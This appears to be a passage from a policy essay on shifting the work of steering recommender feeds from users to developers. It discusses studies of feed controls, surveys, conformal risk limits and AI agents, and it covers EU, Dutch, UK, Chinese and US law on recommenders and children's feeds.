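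The price makes this result hard to interpret. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%. Since only one round could count towards the bonus, this was worth about 29 cents to a risk-neutral person. Anyone who cared only about money should therefore have paid nothing, so even people who judged the algorithms perfectly would have shown no link between payment and gain. The experiment does show that some people overpaid, but a cheaper choice would better test whether they can tell which algorithm serves them.

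Rob would first have to know that independent rankers exist. Middleware that people must seek out mostly helps people like Ines.

### Objections to relying on developers

A developer that steers on people's behalf may misjudge what they want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the true measure of satisfaction, so a developer could misread Rob and still score well. Automatic prompt rewriting failed in a similar way, by changing what people had meant. Developers can avoid many such mistakes by asking people what they want. The risk of misjudgment is a sound objection to steering for people with rare or recently changed tastes, but a weak objection to fixes that almost everyone wants, such as a button that does what its label says.

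A developer that reads people correctly may still be paternalistic. It might decide that Rob shouldn't watch betting clips at all, even on a night when he would stand by his choice to watch them. But a feed without such protection also reflects the company's choices, because the company decided what its formula rewards. Critics also worry that protection stops people from learning to look after themselves. Heidhues and colleagues reply that it can free people's attention for more valuable things, although they accept that very inefficient regulation could do harm. The objection to paternalism still supports limiting the developer's power, since a default that Rob can't easily undo needs a much better justification than one he can reverse with a tap.

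Privacy is a harder problem. To guess what people would want on reflection, a company might track when they are tired, lonely or short of money. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* points out that platforms may use people's data for purposes beyond recommendation. Someone could use a record of Rob's most vulnerable hours to sell him things. *Philosophical Perspectives on Recommender Systems* suggests that privacy controls and clear explanations can increase trust, but Rob would then have more settings to manage. A developer can avoid much of this problem by collecting less data, for instance by giving watch time less weight and obeying explicit requests. The privacy objection therefore applies to defaults that depend on detailed guesses about people, but not to simpler ones.

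The company may also pass on its costs to users. In the earlier example, the engineers cost $2 per user, so even if users paid all of it, they would be better off than if they each spent an hour worth $27. Lost advertising could matter more. If each user brings in $50 a year and the better feed cuts viewing and revenue by a tenth, the company loses $50 million, two and a half times what it spends on engineers. It might respond with more adverts or a subscription fee. Not all of the $50 million is a loss to society, because advertisers can spend it elsewhere, but losing it gives the company a strong reason not to improve the feed.

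That is why the objection about incentives is the most serious. *Towards a pragmatic approach for studying normative recommender systems* observes that providers have more power over a system's design than anyone else and often use that power for their own ends. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) sets out conditions under which a monopolist profits from recommending purchases that reduce welfare. Asking such a company to look after its users voluntarily is unlikely to work.

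But making a developer bear the cost doesn't require trusting it. Calabresi and Melamed's approach makes the party that can fix a problem pay for leaving it unfixed, and some laws already impose such duties. These duties work only if someone outside the company can detect a failure. Auditors can test whether a button removes betting clips, but they can't easily test whether a feed fits Rob's considered interests. A company with a vague duty to serve its users well could do almost nothing and claim to have complied.

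Finally, some people like steering, or at least find it worth the work, as a few participants in the Bonsai study did. Frolov (2026) argues in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions* that studies of friction should count its benefits as well as its drawbacks, and that both vary from person to person. Effort may even make people more committed. Insurance Business' *Why a harder sign-up could get more employees using their benefits* reports research suggesting that a small step at sign-up may help with services people have to keep using, such as fitness apps. These are good reasons to keep the controls, and perhaps to ask new users a question or two, but they don't justify making everyone steer for the sake of those who enjoy it.

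### Whether satisfying preferences is enough

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a feed is better when it gives people more of what they want. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question this in *Like It or Not*. Researchers often justify recommenders by saying that these systems make people better off by estimating and satisfying their preferences. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

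Rob's feed shows why the links between the three matter. He chooses betting clips that he would prefer, on reflection, not to watch. He might also sincerely prefer a feed that makes him miserable, such as one full of news about an ex-girlfriend. If months of recommendations give him a taste for poker, the feed satisfies a preference it helped to create. It would be odd to count that as the same kind of success as finding him the recipes he wanted from the start.

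Using considered interests deals with the first problem and part of the second, because Rob might reject the miserable feed if he thought about it. It doesn't deal with the third, since the feed may also have shaped the views he would use to judge it. A person's considered interests are therefore better evidence than watch time of what is good for them, but they aren't conclusive.

Recommenders can have a more modest justification, which is that they do what people ask. If Rob asks for no betting clips and the app stops showing them, the company doesn't need a theory of what is good for him, because what he sees is largely up to him. Much the same is true of search. This justification covers much less of what a feed does by default, because Rob never asked for most of it. The less a company can show that its default is good for people, the more it needs their permission, and the easier it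 should be for them to refuse.

### Which arrangement fits which case

The best arrangement depends mainly on who has the information, how many people share the problem, and whether outsiders can check the result.

| Situation | Who should do the work | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Many people need the same fix, and outsiders can test it | The developer | The developer |
| Only the user knows the answer, as with a rare or recently changed taste | The user, after a quick question from the developer | The developer pays to make answering easy and effective |
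| The developer profits from a poor fit that outsiders can't easily measure | An independent ranker, if people can find and judge one | The developer gives it access; users or public money pay for the rest |
| The same skill helps with many systems | Schools and other teachers | The public |
| People disagree about what is good for them | Users choose, starting from a default that they can easily reverse | The developer |

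Rob's betting clips fall into more than one row. The company knows how its ranking works, Rob knows that he regrets the clips, and neither can easily solve the problem alone. The company could ask him when a clip ends whether he wants fewer like it, then act on his answer even if he finishes the next one. An outside auditor could check that it does. Rob would still have to answer, and if he said he wanted more betting clips, he would get them.

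## Designing systems that need less steering

A developer can take on the work of steering in several ways, some of which still leave Rob with a lot to do. The table orders them from the most work for users to the least.

| Option | What the user still has to do | Main cost to the developer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier controls | Notice a problem and use the control, often repeatedly | Design work, and lost views when people use the control | Few people use it |
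| One-time questions | Answer once, then keep the answers up to date | Some new users give up at sign-up | People forget what they chose |
| Prompts at the right moment | Answer short questions during use | Interrupted sessions and extra computing | Prompts annoy people or give them false confidence |
| Protective defaults | Change the default if it doesn't suit them | Fewer items to show | The default overlooks people who never complain |
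| Ranking by considered interests | Answer an occasional survey | Running surveys, and perhaps lost viewing | The survey measures something else |
| Agents that steer for the user | Get an agent and tell it what they want | Giving agents access and losing some control of the feed | The best agents go to people who already had an advantage |

### Easier controls

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Most participants said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased use up to tenfold through measures such as prompting users and making controls easier to find. A tenfold rise from 3% would still leave 70% of users without any benefit.

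The "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons described in Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) have only a temporary effect, like the Threads requests that expire after three days. Users can say more in typed requests, such as those in "Your Algorithm", but workshop participants doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

Controls that can express more also take more work. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension that reorders a person's feed on X by values such as wisdom or equality. They started with 145 values from six published frameworks, removed those that can't apply to a single post, merged those that tended to appear together, and ended up with 78. The user gives each chosen value $v$ a weight $w_v$ between −1 and 1. A language model rates how strongly post $i$ expresses it, $r_{i,v}$,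 as 0, 1 or 2. The post's score is then

$$s_i = \sum_v r_{i,v}\, w_v.$$

Suppose Ines gives "Wisdom" a weight of 0.8 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" a weight of −0.5. A very wise post that looks slightly like spam scores 1.1, and a slightly wise post with no sign of spam scores 0.8, so the first appears higher. Collecting and reordering about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds.

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried a smaller set of values and then all 78, and 10 preferred the full library. They also ran a ten-minute experiment with 257 people, 44 of whom had the full library while the others had one of six smaller sets. People with the full library gave a weight to about half of the values, and 32% of them weighted even the least popular one. Tastes vary, which supports offering a wide choice. But the experiment only tracked which values people chose, so it doesn't show that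 the reordered feeds served them better. The participants were also paid to explore the tool, and someone who has never pressed "Not interested" seems unlikely to set weights for 38 values.

The extension also works only on posts that X has already selected, so it can't show Ines anything that X left out.

### Asking once or asking along the way

A system can ask people about a problem instead of relying on them to notice it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared asking people during use with leaving them to manage a settings page.

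Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users name topics they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, AI models generate a description of each upcoming video from its title, thumbnails and other details, and the extension compares that description with the user's topics. If the comparison doesn't settle whether a video fits, the extension prompts the user for input. If someone dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, it suggests adding video games to the topics to avoid.

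Compass hides videos on those topics. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match something the user wants, it searches for such videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab to influence YouTube's algorithm. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.

Fifteen people from a university population took part in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version that adjusted the feed only when they created a preference or pressed a button on the settings page.

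| | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed on topics users wanted more of | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time on those topics | 59% | 21% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of automatic steering, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

One person in the settings group forgot that the tool existed. Both groups found their version easy to use, with nearly identical usability scores, so the extra questions don't seem to have bothered people much.

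The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw, though with 15 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both versions kept hiding a topic once the user had named it, so Rob might need to answer only one question about betting.

Compass also steered YouTube more often without being asked, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to this. A company that runs its own feed wouldn't need the background tab, because it could apply the answers directly to its ranking. It would still have to find out whether people like Rob would answer the questions without being paid $80 and helped to install the software.

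### Defaults with a guaranteed limit

A default works even for people who ignore every question. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a court case, about hiding the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn this setting on, 0.72% did. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. The rest turned it off, so many people will change a default they notice and dislike. This eases the worry that defaults are paternalistic, but it also means that a protective default may not protect people for long if they find it dull, as many teenagers found youth mode.

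A company could also put a limit on how much unwanted content its default feed contains. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, do this with a statistical method called conformal risk control. Let $R(S)$ be the share of a set of recommendations $S$ that a user flags as unwanted, and let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable share, such as 1%. The system removes every video whose score is below a cut-off $\lambda$. With the cut-off $\hat\lambda$ that the method selects, the guarantee is

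$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(S_{\hat\lambda})\right] \le \alpha.$$

In words, a new user will on average flag no more than a share $\alpha$ of what the system recommends.

To find the cut-off, the company takes past records from $n$ users and calculates $\hat R(\lambda)$, the average share they would have flagged at each possible cut-off. It then picks the lowest cut-off for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

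The second term allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags everything. With a limit of 1%, the average in the records can be at most about 0.9% if they cover 999 people, and it has to be zero if they cover 99.

The method works with any ranking model and needs no retraining, so it takes the developer little effort to run. It assumes that new users resemble the people in the records, and that a stricter cut-off never increases the flagged share. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so some users may flag much more. For example, the average is 1% if 95% of users flag nothing and the other 5% flag a fifth of what they see.

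De Toni and colleagues tested the method on records from Kuaishou (Kwai), which cover 27,000 users for a month in spring 2022. About 29% of those users flagged at least one video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report". Among the users who flagged a video, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in a hundred, and about 8% were later shown a video they had already flagged.

In the tests, the flagged share stayed within the limit, but removing videos shortened people's lists. The researchers therefore filled the gaps with videos that the user had already watched and not flagged. This broke the guarantee at first, because people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing. Leaving out videos that the user had skipped the first time restored the guarantee. Replacing videos also harmed ranking quality less than removing them did. The tests used past records, so nobody's live feed changed.

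The other 71% flagged nothing that month, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. For someone who never flags anything, $R(S)$ is zero whatever the app shows. Rob's feed could be all betting clips and still meet the limit. The replacements could make things worse for him, because he watches betting clips to the end and never flags them, so the method would count them as safe.

If a company included people like Rob, who flag nothing, in its average, the limit would be looser for everyone else. With 71% of users flagging nothing, an average of 1% would allow the other 29% to flag about 3.4% of what they see.

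People who flag a lot have the opposite effect. The tests used one cut-off for everyone, and frequent flaggers pushed it up, so the system filtered more for other users than their own flags required. De Toni and colleagues consider this overly cautious and suggest setting a personal cut-off for each user with enough data. But for people like Rob, who never flag what they dislike, the extra filtering may be the only protection they get, because a personal cut-off based on their flags would filter out nothing.

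A company could avoid much of this problem by defining $R(S)$ through surveys of randomly chosen users, because a survey can reach people who never press a button.

### Ranking by surveys and quality

Many companies already run such surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used people's answers about individual posts to train models that predict how everyone else would answer. If many people who finish betting clips say the clips were a waste of time, a platform could use such a model to demote betting clips for Rob without asking him. The approach works best for regrets that many people share. It is also imprecise, since one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

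Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. Before the survey, Meta inferred interests with simple rules, and when the rules predicted a match, viewers agreed 48% of the time. When a model trained on the survey answers predicted a match, they agreed 63% of the time. Meta then added the model's predictions to its ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users.

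In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a different question on a large social media platform: how likely is the viewer to return for more posts like this? The table compares these experiments with older ones that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Some of the older experiments used quality signals, which are post scores that are the same for every viewer.

| Change to the ranking | Result |
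|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Activity was higher after a month but lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had recovered and grown by three months |
| Facebook favoured "meaningful social interactions" | 0.5% more people gave the highest satisfaction rating, with no difference in general well-being |
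| Facebook added predicted interest to the ranking of Reels | High survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.8%, and engagement rose 5.2% |
| A large platform added predicted intention to return | Over 14 days, sessions per user rose 0.03% and "Not interested" feedback fell 2.6% |

Better rankings can therefore pay for themselves, but a company that judges every change after two weeks might abandon one that would have paid for itself after three months. The fall in "Not interested" feedback is a small sign that users needed to steer less. Satisfaction with a platform as a whole is much harder to change, and most ranking changes affect it too little for a normal experiment to detect.

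Dropping predicted engagement altogether has its own problems. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources was 70% larger on Facebook and 20% larger on Instagram.

The choice of survey question matters. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how much the answers helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. The question about returning helped, but the questions about interests and about whether a video was worth the viewer's time made no significant difference. A company that wants people to return would choose the question about returning and might drop the one about worth, which comes closest of the three to measuring considered interests. Rob could truthfully answer that he is very likely to come back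 for more betting clips.

Surveys may still help people about whom a company knows little. Someone who opens an app for ten minutes a day may get the least from a model that relies on past behaviour. For users with little history, the survey answer about returning improved predictions from 0.63 to 0.70 on a standard measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But Meta says it has not yet achieved better service for such users with its interest survey.

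### Assistants that ask, guess or remember

When Rob types "dinner ideas", an assistant could ask about allergies and cooking time before it answers. He would then only have to supply the facts, without working out which ones matter.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip, and half of the people answered two clarifying questions before each reply. Everyone judged three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one reply proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

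| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Some of their extra trust in the replies was deserved, because the replies followed the preferences they had just given. But they were hardly better at telling good replies from flawed ones. They accepted good replies 24 percentage points more often than flawed ones, compared with 22 points without questions. They accepted 60% of replies with an error in a part of the task they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had got a point right because it had asked about it.

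The experiment compared questions with no questions, but it didn't compare novices with experts. Novices would probably benefit more from the questions, but would also be harmed more by checking less. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people who took a test with an AI assistant's help, found that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, while others often didn't.

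The same study shows why an assistant shouldn't guess a person's expertise from their wording. Novices often typed the exam questions almost word for word, despite instructions not to. Their queries were longer, contained more jargon and looked more expert. An assistant that relied on wording could give its most technical explanations to the people least able to follow them. Asking "Have you done this before?" would be more reliable and take a few seconds.

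Memory could narrow the gap by adding Rob's nut allergy to his next two-word request. It could also widen the gap, because Ines tells the assistant more and is more likely to notice when a memory is wrong. Giving novices and experts the same tasks with memory on and off would show which effect is larger.

### Agents that steer for the user

Compass already behaves like an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks with little supervision, when it watches and likes videos on the user's behalf. Barua and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could use the same technique to shape someone else's feed, such as an elderly parent's. Ines could do this for Rob. The simulated likes would make the company's data less reliable, as human steering does in Cen and colleagues' model, and a company that objects could try to block them.

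An agent can save Rob from having to steer only if he can get a good one and tell it what he wants. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or when their agents differ in quality or number. The clearest evidence comes from bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then negotiated without human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or by the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

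Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once preferred their results with Haiku. In another set of simulated negotiations, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more, a smaller disadvantage.

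Evidence is mixed on whether skill at instructing agents improves results. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significant benefit once Anthropic had accounted for their higher asking prices. But *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found that results varied at least as much between people who used agents as between people who negotiated for themselves. Some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goals, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency". *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which participants wrote the agents' prompts. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, an agent's style also affected its results.

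The interviews may explain part of this difference. In the other two studies, people wrote their own instructions, whereas in Project Deal, Claude asked them what they wanted. That could help people who are bad at writing instructions, although probably few of the participants, who were Anthropic employees, had that problem. The interviews also missed things. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

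*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline agent service, and credentials that let people's agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users.

A baseline service would probably help people more with their feeds than in markets. Rob's agent only has to recognise betting clips to hide them, and it works just as well for him if Ines has a better agent. In a sale, a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so a person with a decent agent can still end up worse off against someone with a stronger one. But Rob is unlikely to look for an agent, just as he is unlikely to look for an independent ranker, so the agent would probably have to come with his phone and start by asking him a few questions.

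## Using law to move the cost to developers

A company that profits from Rob's late-night viewing has little reason to build him a better default unless a law requires it to. But many laws on recommenders only require the company to give people a way to steer the system. How much work a law takes off users depends on what it requires the company to do.

| Duty on the company | Example | What the user still has to do |
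|---|---|---|
| Explain how the feed works | Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Read the explanation and work out how to use it |
| Offer a control | Article 38 of the same law, on a feed without profiling | Learn that the control exists, find it and use it, perhaps repeatedly |
| Make a choice last | A Dutch court's 2025 order against Meta | The same, but only once |
| Set a protective default | New York's and California's laws on children's feeds | Nothing, unless the default doesn't suit them |
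| Achieve a result | Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, on reducing risks | Nothing, if someone can tell whether the company has succeeded |

### Explanations and a second feed

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in its recommender, why they matter, and any options for changing them. If the platform offers several versions of the feed, people must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the feed.

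Ines might learn from such an explanation which of her signals affect her recommendations. Rob would first have to open the terms and conditions, and even then he would only have read about the feed.

Article 38 goes further, but applies only to very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explained in a complaint against YouTube that personal data such as online behaviour must not determine what appears in that version or in what order.

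This is an imprecise remedy for someone in Rob's position. On Facebook and Instagram, the alternative is a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows, which would remove strangers' recipes as well as their betting clips. Giving "Not interested" more weight than watch time would probably help him more, but neither article requires companies to do that.

It is hard to say how many people choose the feed without profiling. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was trying to find out in 2025. That August it sought experts to model how often people switch to such a feed or use other controls, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). A related €250,000 contract, *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, called for a panel that represents platforms' users by age, gender and computer literacy.

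Figures for other controls suggest that take-up could be low. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out a keyword or hashtag by March 2025. TikTok has well over 130 million monthly users there, so less than about 2% had used the filter.

The DSA also requires yearly independent audits, but these may miss the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audit reports, found that YouTube's auditors had checked whether changing the options changed the recommendations. A control that nobody can find could pass such a test. The auditors overlooked how people experience the controls, and the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical.

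### The cost of choosing again

When the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in September 2025, Meta already offered a chronological feed. But the profiled feed returned whenever someone reopened Facebook or Instagram, or moved to another section and came back. The chronological feed was also hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages, according to Bits of Freedom (2025).

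Suppose someone opens Instagram ten times a day and needs three seconds to switch feeds. If the app resets the choice after each visit, switching takes about three hours a year, while a saved choice takes three seconds in total. The reset also discourages people who would gain only a little. If the chronological feed is worth two seconds of effort per visit to someone, a three-second switch is never worthwhile when it has to be repeated every time, but it is worthwhile by the second visit if the app saves it.

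On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, finding that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA. It also found that Meta had violated Article 25's ban on manipulative design by making people choose again and again, which caused "choice fatigue". The court reasoned that moving between sections of an app is not a decision to return to the profiled feed.

The court gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders, which applied only to the Netherlands. Meta had to keep a user's choice of feed when they changed section or closed and reopened the app. It also had to make the choice directly and easily accessible on Facebook's homepage, on the homepage of Instagram's Android app, and in the Reels sections of both services. The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

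Bits of Freedom had brought an urgent case because of the Dutch election on October 29, but voters didn't get the change in time. Meta argued that the change affected the core of its systems and needed approval from Apple and Google. The day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the orders until December 31. It accepted that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks.

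Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, though it said that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of technical problems. By then it had dropped its main objections from the appeal but reserved them for a full trial. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit in 50 days, after which further delay would have cost it nothing. Even the new limit equals less than 40 minutes of Meta's revenue, which was about $164 billion in 2024.

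The appeal judges rejected a complaint about the small "v" beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app, which opens the menu of feeds, because they thought it plausible that users would recognise a drop-down menu. A test with people who rarely change settings would have been better evidence. The judges also didn't rule on the features that people lose by switching feeds, because Bits of Freedom had not tied a claim to them. The orders therefore spared users from repeating their choice, but users still have to find the menu and give up those features when they switch.

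Checking compliance took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes how the group tested the apps very often with help from users and technical experts. Meta was releasing the changes in stages and showing different designs to different people, so the testers couldn't always tell an experiment from a bug or a breach. By August, Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders.

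Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the facts. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not yet issued its own interpretation of what counts as easy access, and asks whether people will use the control now that they have it. Rob probably won't, because he still sees the profiled feed unless he changes it, and the app can't save his choice until he makes one.

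### Defaults for children

Lawmakers have been more willing to set defaults for children than for adults. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that children can use to give children a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, so children are protected without having to do anything.

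In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission says platforms should rely more on what children say they want than on their behaviour, let them reset their feeds, and turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. This would shift much of the work of steering to the company. But the guidelines are not binding, as ÖIAT's *Private by Default, Protected by Design?* (2026), an Austrian assessment of four platforms, points out. The German consumer federation vzbv argues in *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026) that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all violate Article 28 itself.

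Britain combines defaults with controls. Under the data protection regulator's children's code, services should switch profiling off by default for children unless they have a compelling reason not to. Since July 2025, Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act have directed services to keep the most harmful content, such as posts that encourage self-harm, out of children's feeds. Larger services that pose enough risk must also let children give negative feedback on recommendations and take it into account.

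The feedback measure still relies on children pressing a button, and teenagers' use of "Dislike" fell during 2025 despite the new duty. This is weak evidence about the measure as a whole, because most large apps already had such buttons and the duty could have made them work better.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to users of all ages. Article 17 requires providers to offer a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations, and to stop them immediately when a user does so. Providers must also let users select or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. That could suit Rob better than the EU's second feed, because he could delete "betting" and keep "cooking", but he would still have to find the list of labels.

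Article 18 forbids using recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet and requires providers to develop versions suited to minors. Douyin and Kwai have such versions, called youth modes. These filtered out harmful videos, but most of the surveyed pupils didn't use them.

Article 19 is unusual in naming older people. Providers must consider their needs in travel, health care, shopping and everyday errands, and offer services that suit them. This at least takes into account that people differ in what they can manage, but the wording is so general that a company could claim to comply by enlarging its text.

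New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, set a firmer default. Platforms may not give minors an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. They may still show posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. The child does not have to adjust the feed, but the company has to establish users' ages, and a parent has to act if the family wants personalised recommendations.

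Neither law took full effect immediately. New York's depended on detailed rules, which the state's attorney general published in draft in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand at an early stage of a legal challenge.

### Duties to get results

The DSA also comes close to imposing a duty to achieve a result. Very large platforms must assess each year the risks their services pose, including risks to children's safety and people's mental health, and Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. In principle, Rob could benefit from these measures without changing any settings.

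The word "effective" has been hard to enforce. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's risk reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. The first two rounds of reports listed safety tools but included no measurements of whether the tools worked, though the internal documents show that the companies had such measurements.

According to a report by one of the plaintiffs' experts, TikTok's daily screen-time reminders had an adoption rate of 77% to 91% between January 2024 and January 2025, after the company turned them on by default. Only about 1.5% of users adopted screen-time breaks, and between 0.7% and 1.8% adopted sleep reminders. Another expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Between 20% and 59% of users told TikTok that they wanted more help managing their time, so lack of demand doesn't seem to explain the gap.

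But a default can reach nearly everyone and still change little. TikTok's leadership reportedly accepted a drop of up to 5% in time spent when it approved screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app, that is 12 minutes. Tests found that the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. A law that only requires a company to provide a tool, even one on by default, would allow a tool with this little effect.

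These figures should be treated with some caution because most of the released documents support the plaintiffs, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence. Some also predate newer safety features.

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, including minors and "vulnerable adults". In July it reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. If the Commission makes a final decision against a company, it can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum would be nearly $10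 billion, far more than the Dutch penalty.

Adults who struggle to stop scrolling would benefit if these cases forced a redesign. But none of the provisions described here requires a company to report how well its system serves people with different amounts of skill, time or self-control. California's SB 976 came closest. It required platforms to publish how many minors used them, how many had a parent's consent for an addictive feed, and how many had the law's protective settings switched on. A federal judge blocked that requirement at the end of 2024. The figures would not have shown whose feeds had improved.

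### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover addictive features and manipulative design. It would replace an older directive with rules that apply directly in every EU country, and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal relies heavily on the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states could still change both.

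In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 for each person in the EU. That total includes the value of lost time, so it covers some of the effort that companies impose on people.

It is less clear whether the proposal would move that effort to companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would add an off switch for addictive features. Users would still have to turn those features off themselves. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. If the switch is easy to find and the app remembers the setting, Ines would need to turn off autoplay only once. Rob would benefit more from a law that made companies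 leave autoplay off until he asked for it.

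## Checking whether the cost has moved

Suppose the company behind Rob's app changes its feed and announces a year later that people spend over 60% less time adjusting it. The app may be making those adjustments for them, or they may have given up. To find out, an investigator has to measure both how much effort people make and how well the app serves them. The measurements have to start before the change, because nobody can recreate last year's feeds afterwards.

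### A before-and-after test

The investigator first sorts people into groups using a short quiz on the controls, a self-control questionnaire and a question about free time. These measure what steering requires better than age alone does, because old and young people differ only modestly in what they know about algorithms. People should then stay in the same group throughout. If the investigator instead classed people as skilled because their feeds were good at the start, some would be in the skilled group by luck, and the gap between groups would shrink by the second measurement even if nothing had changed.

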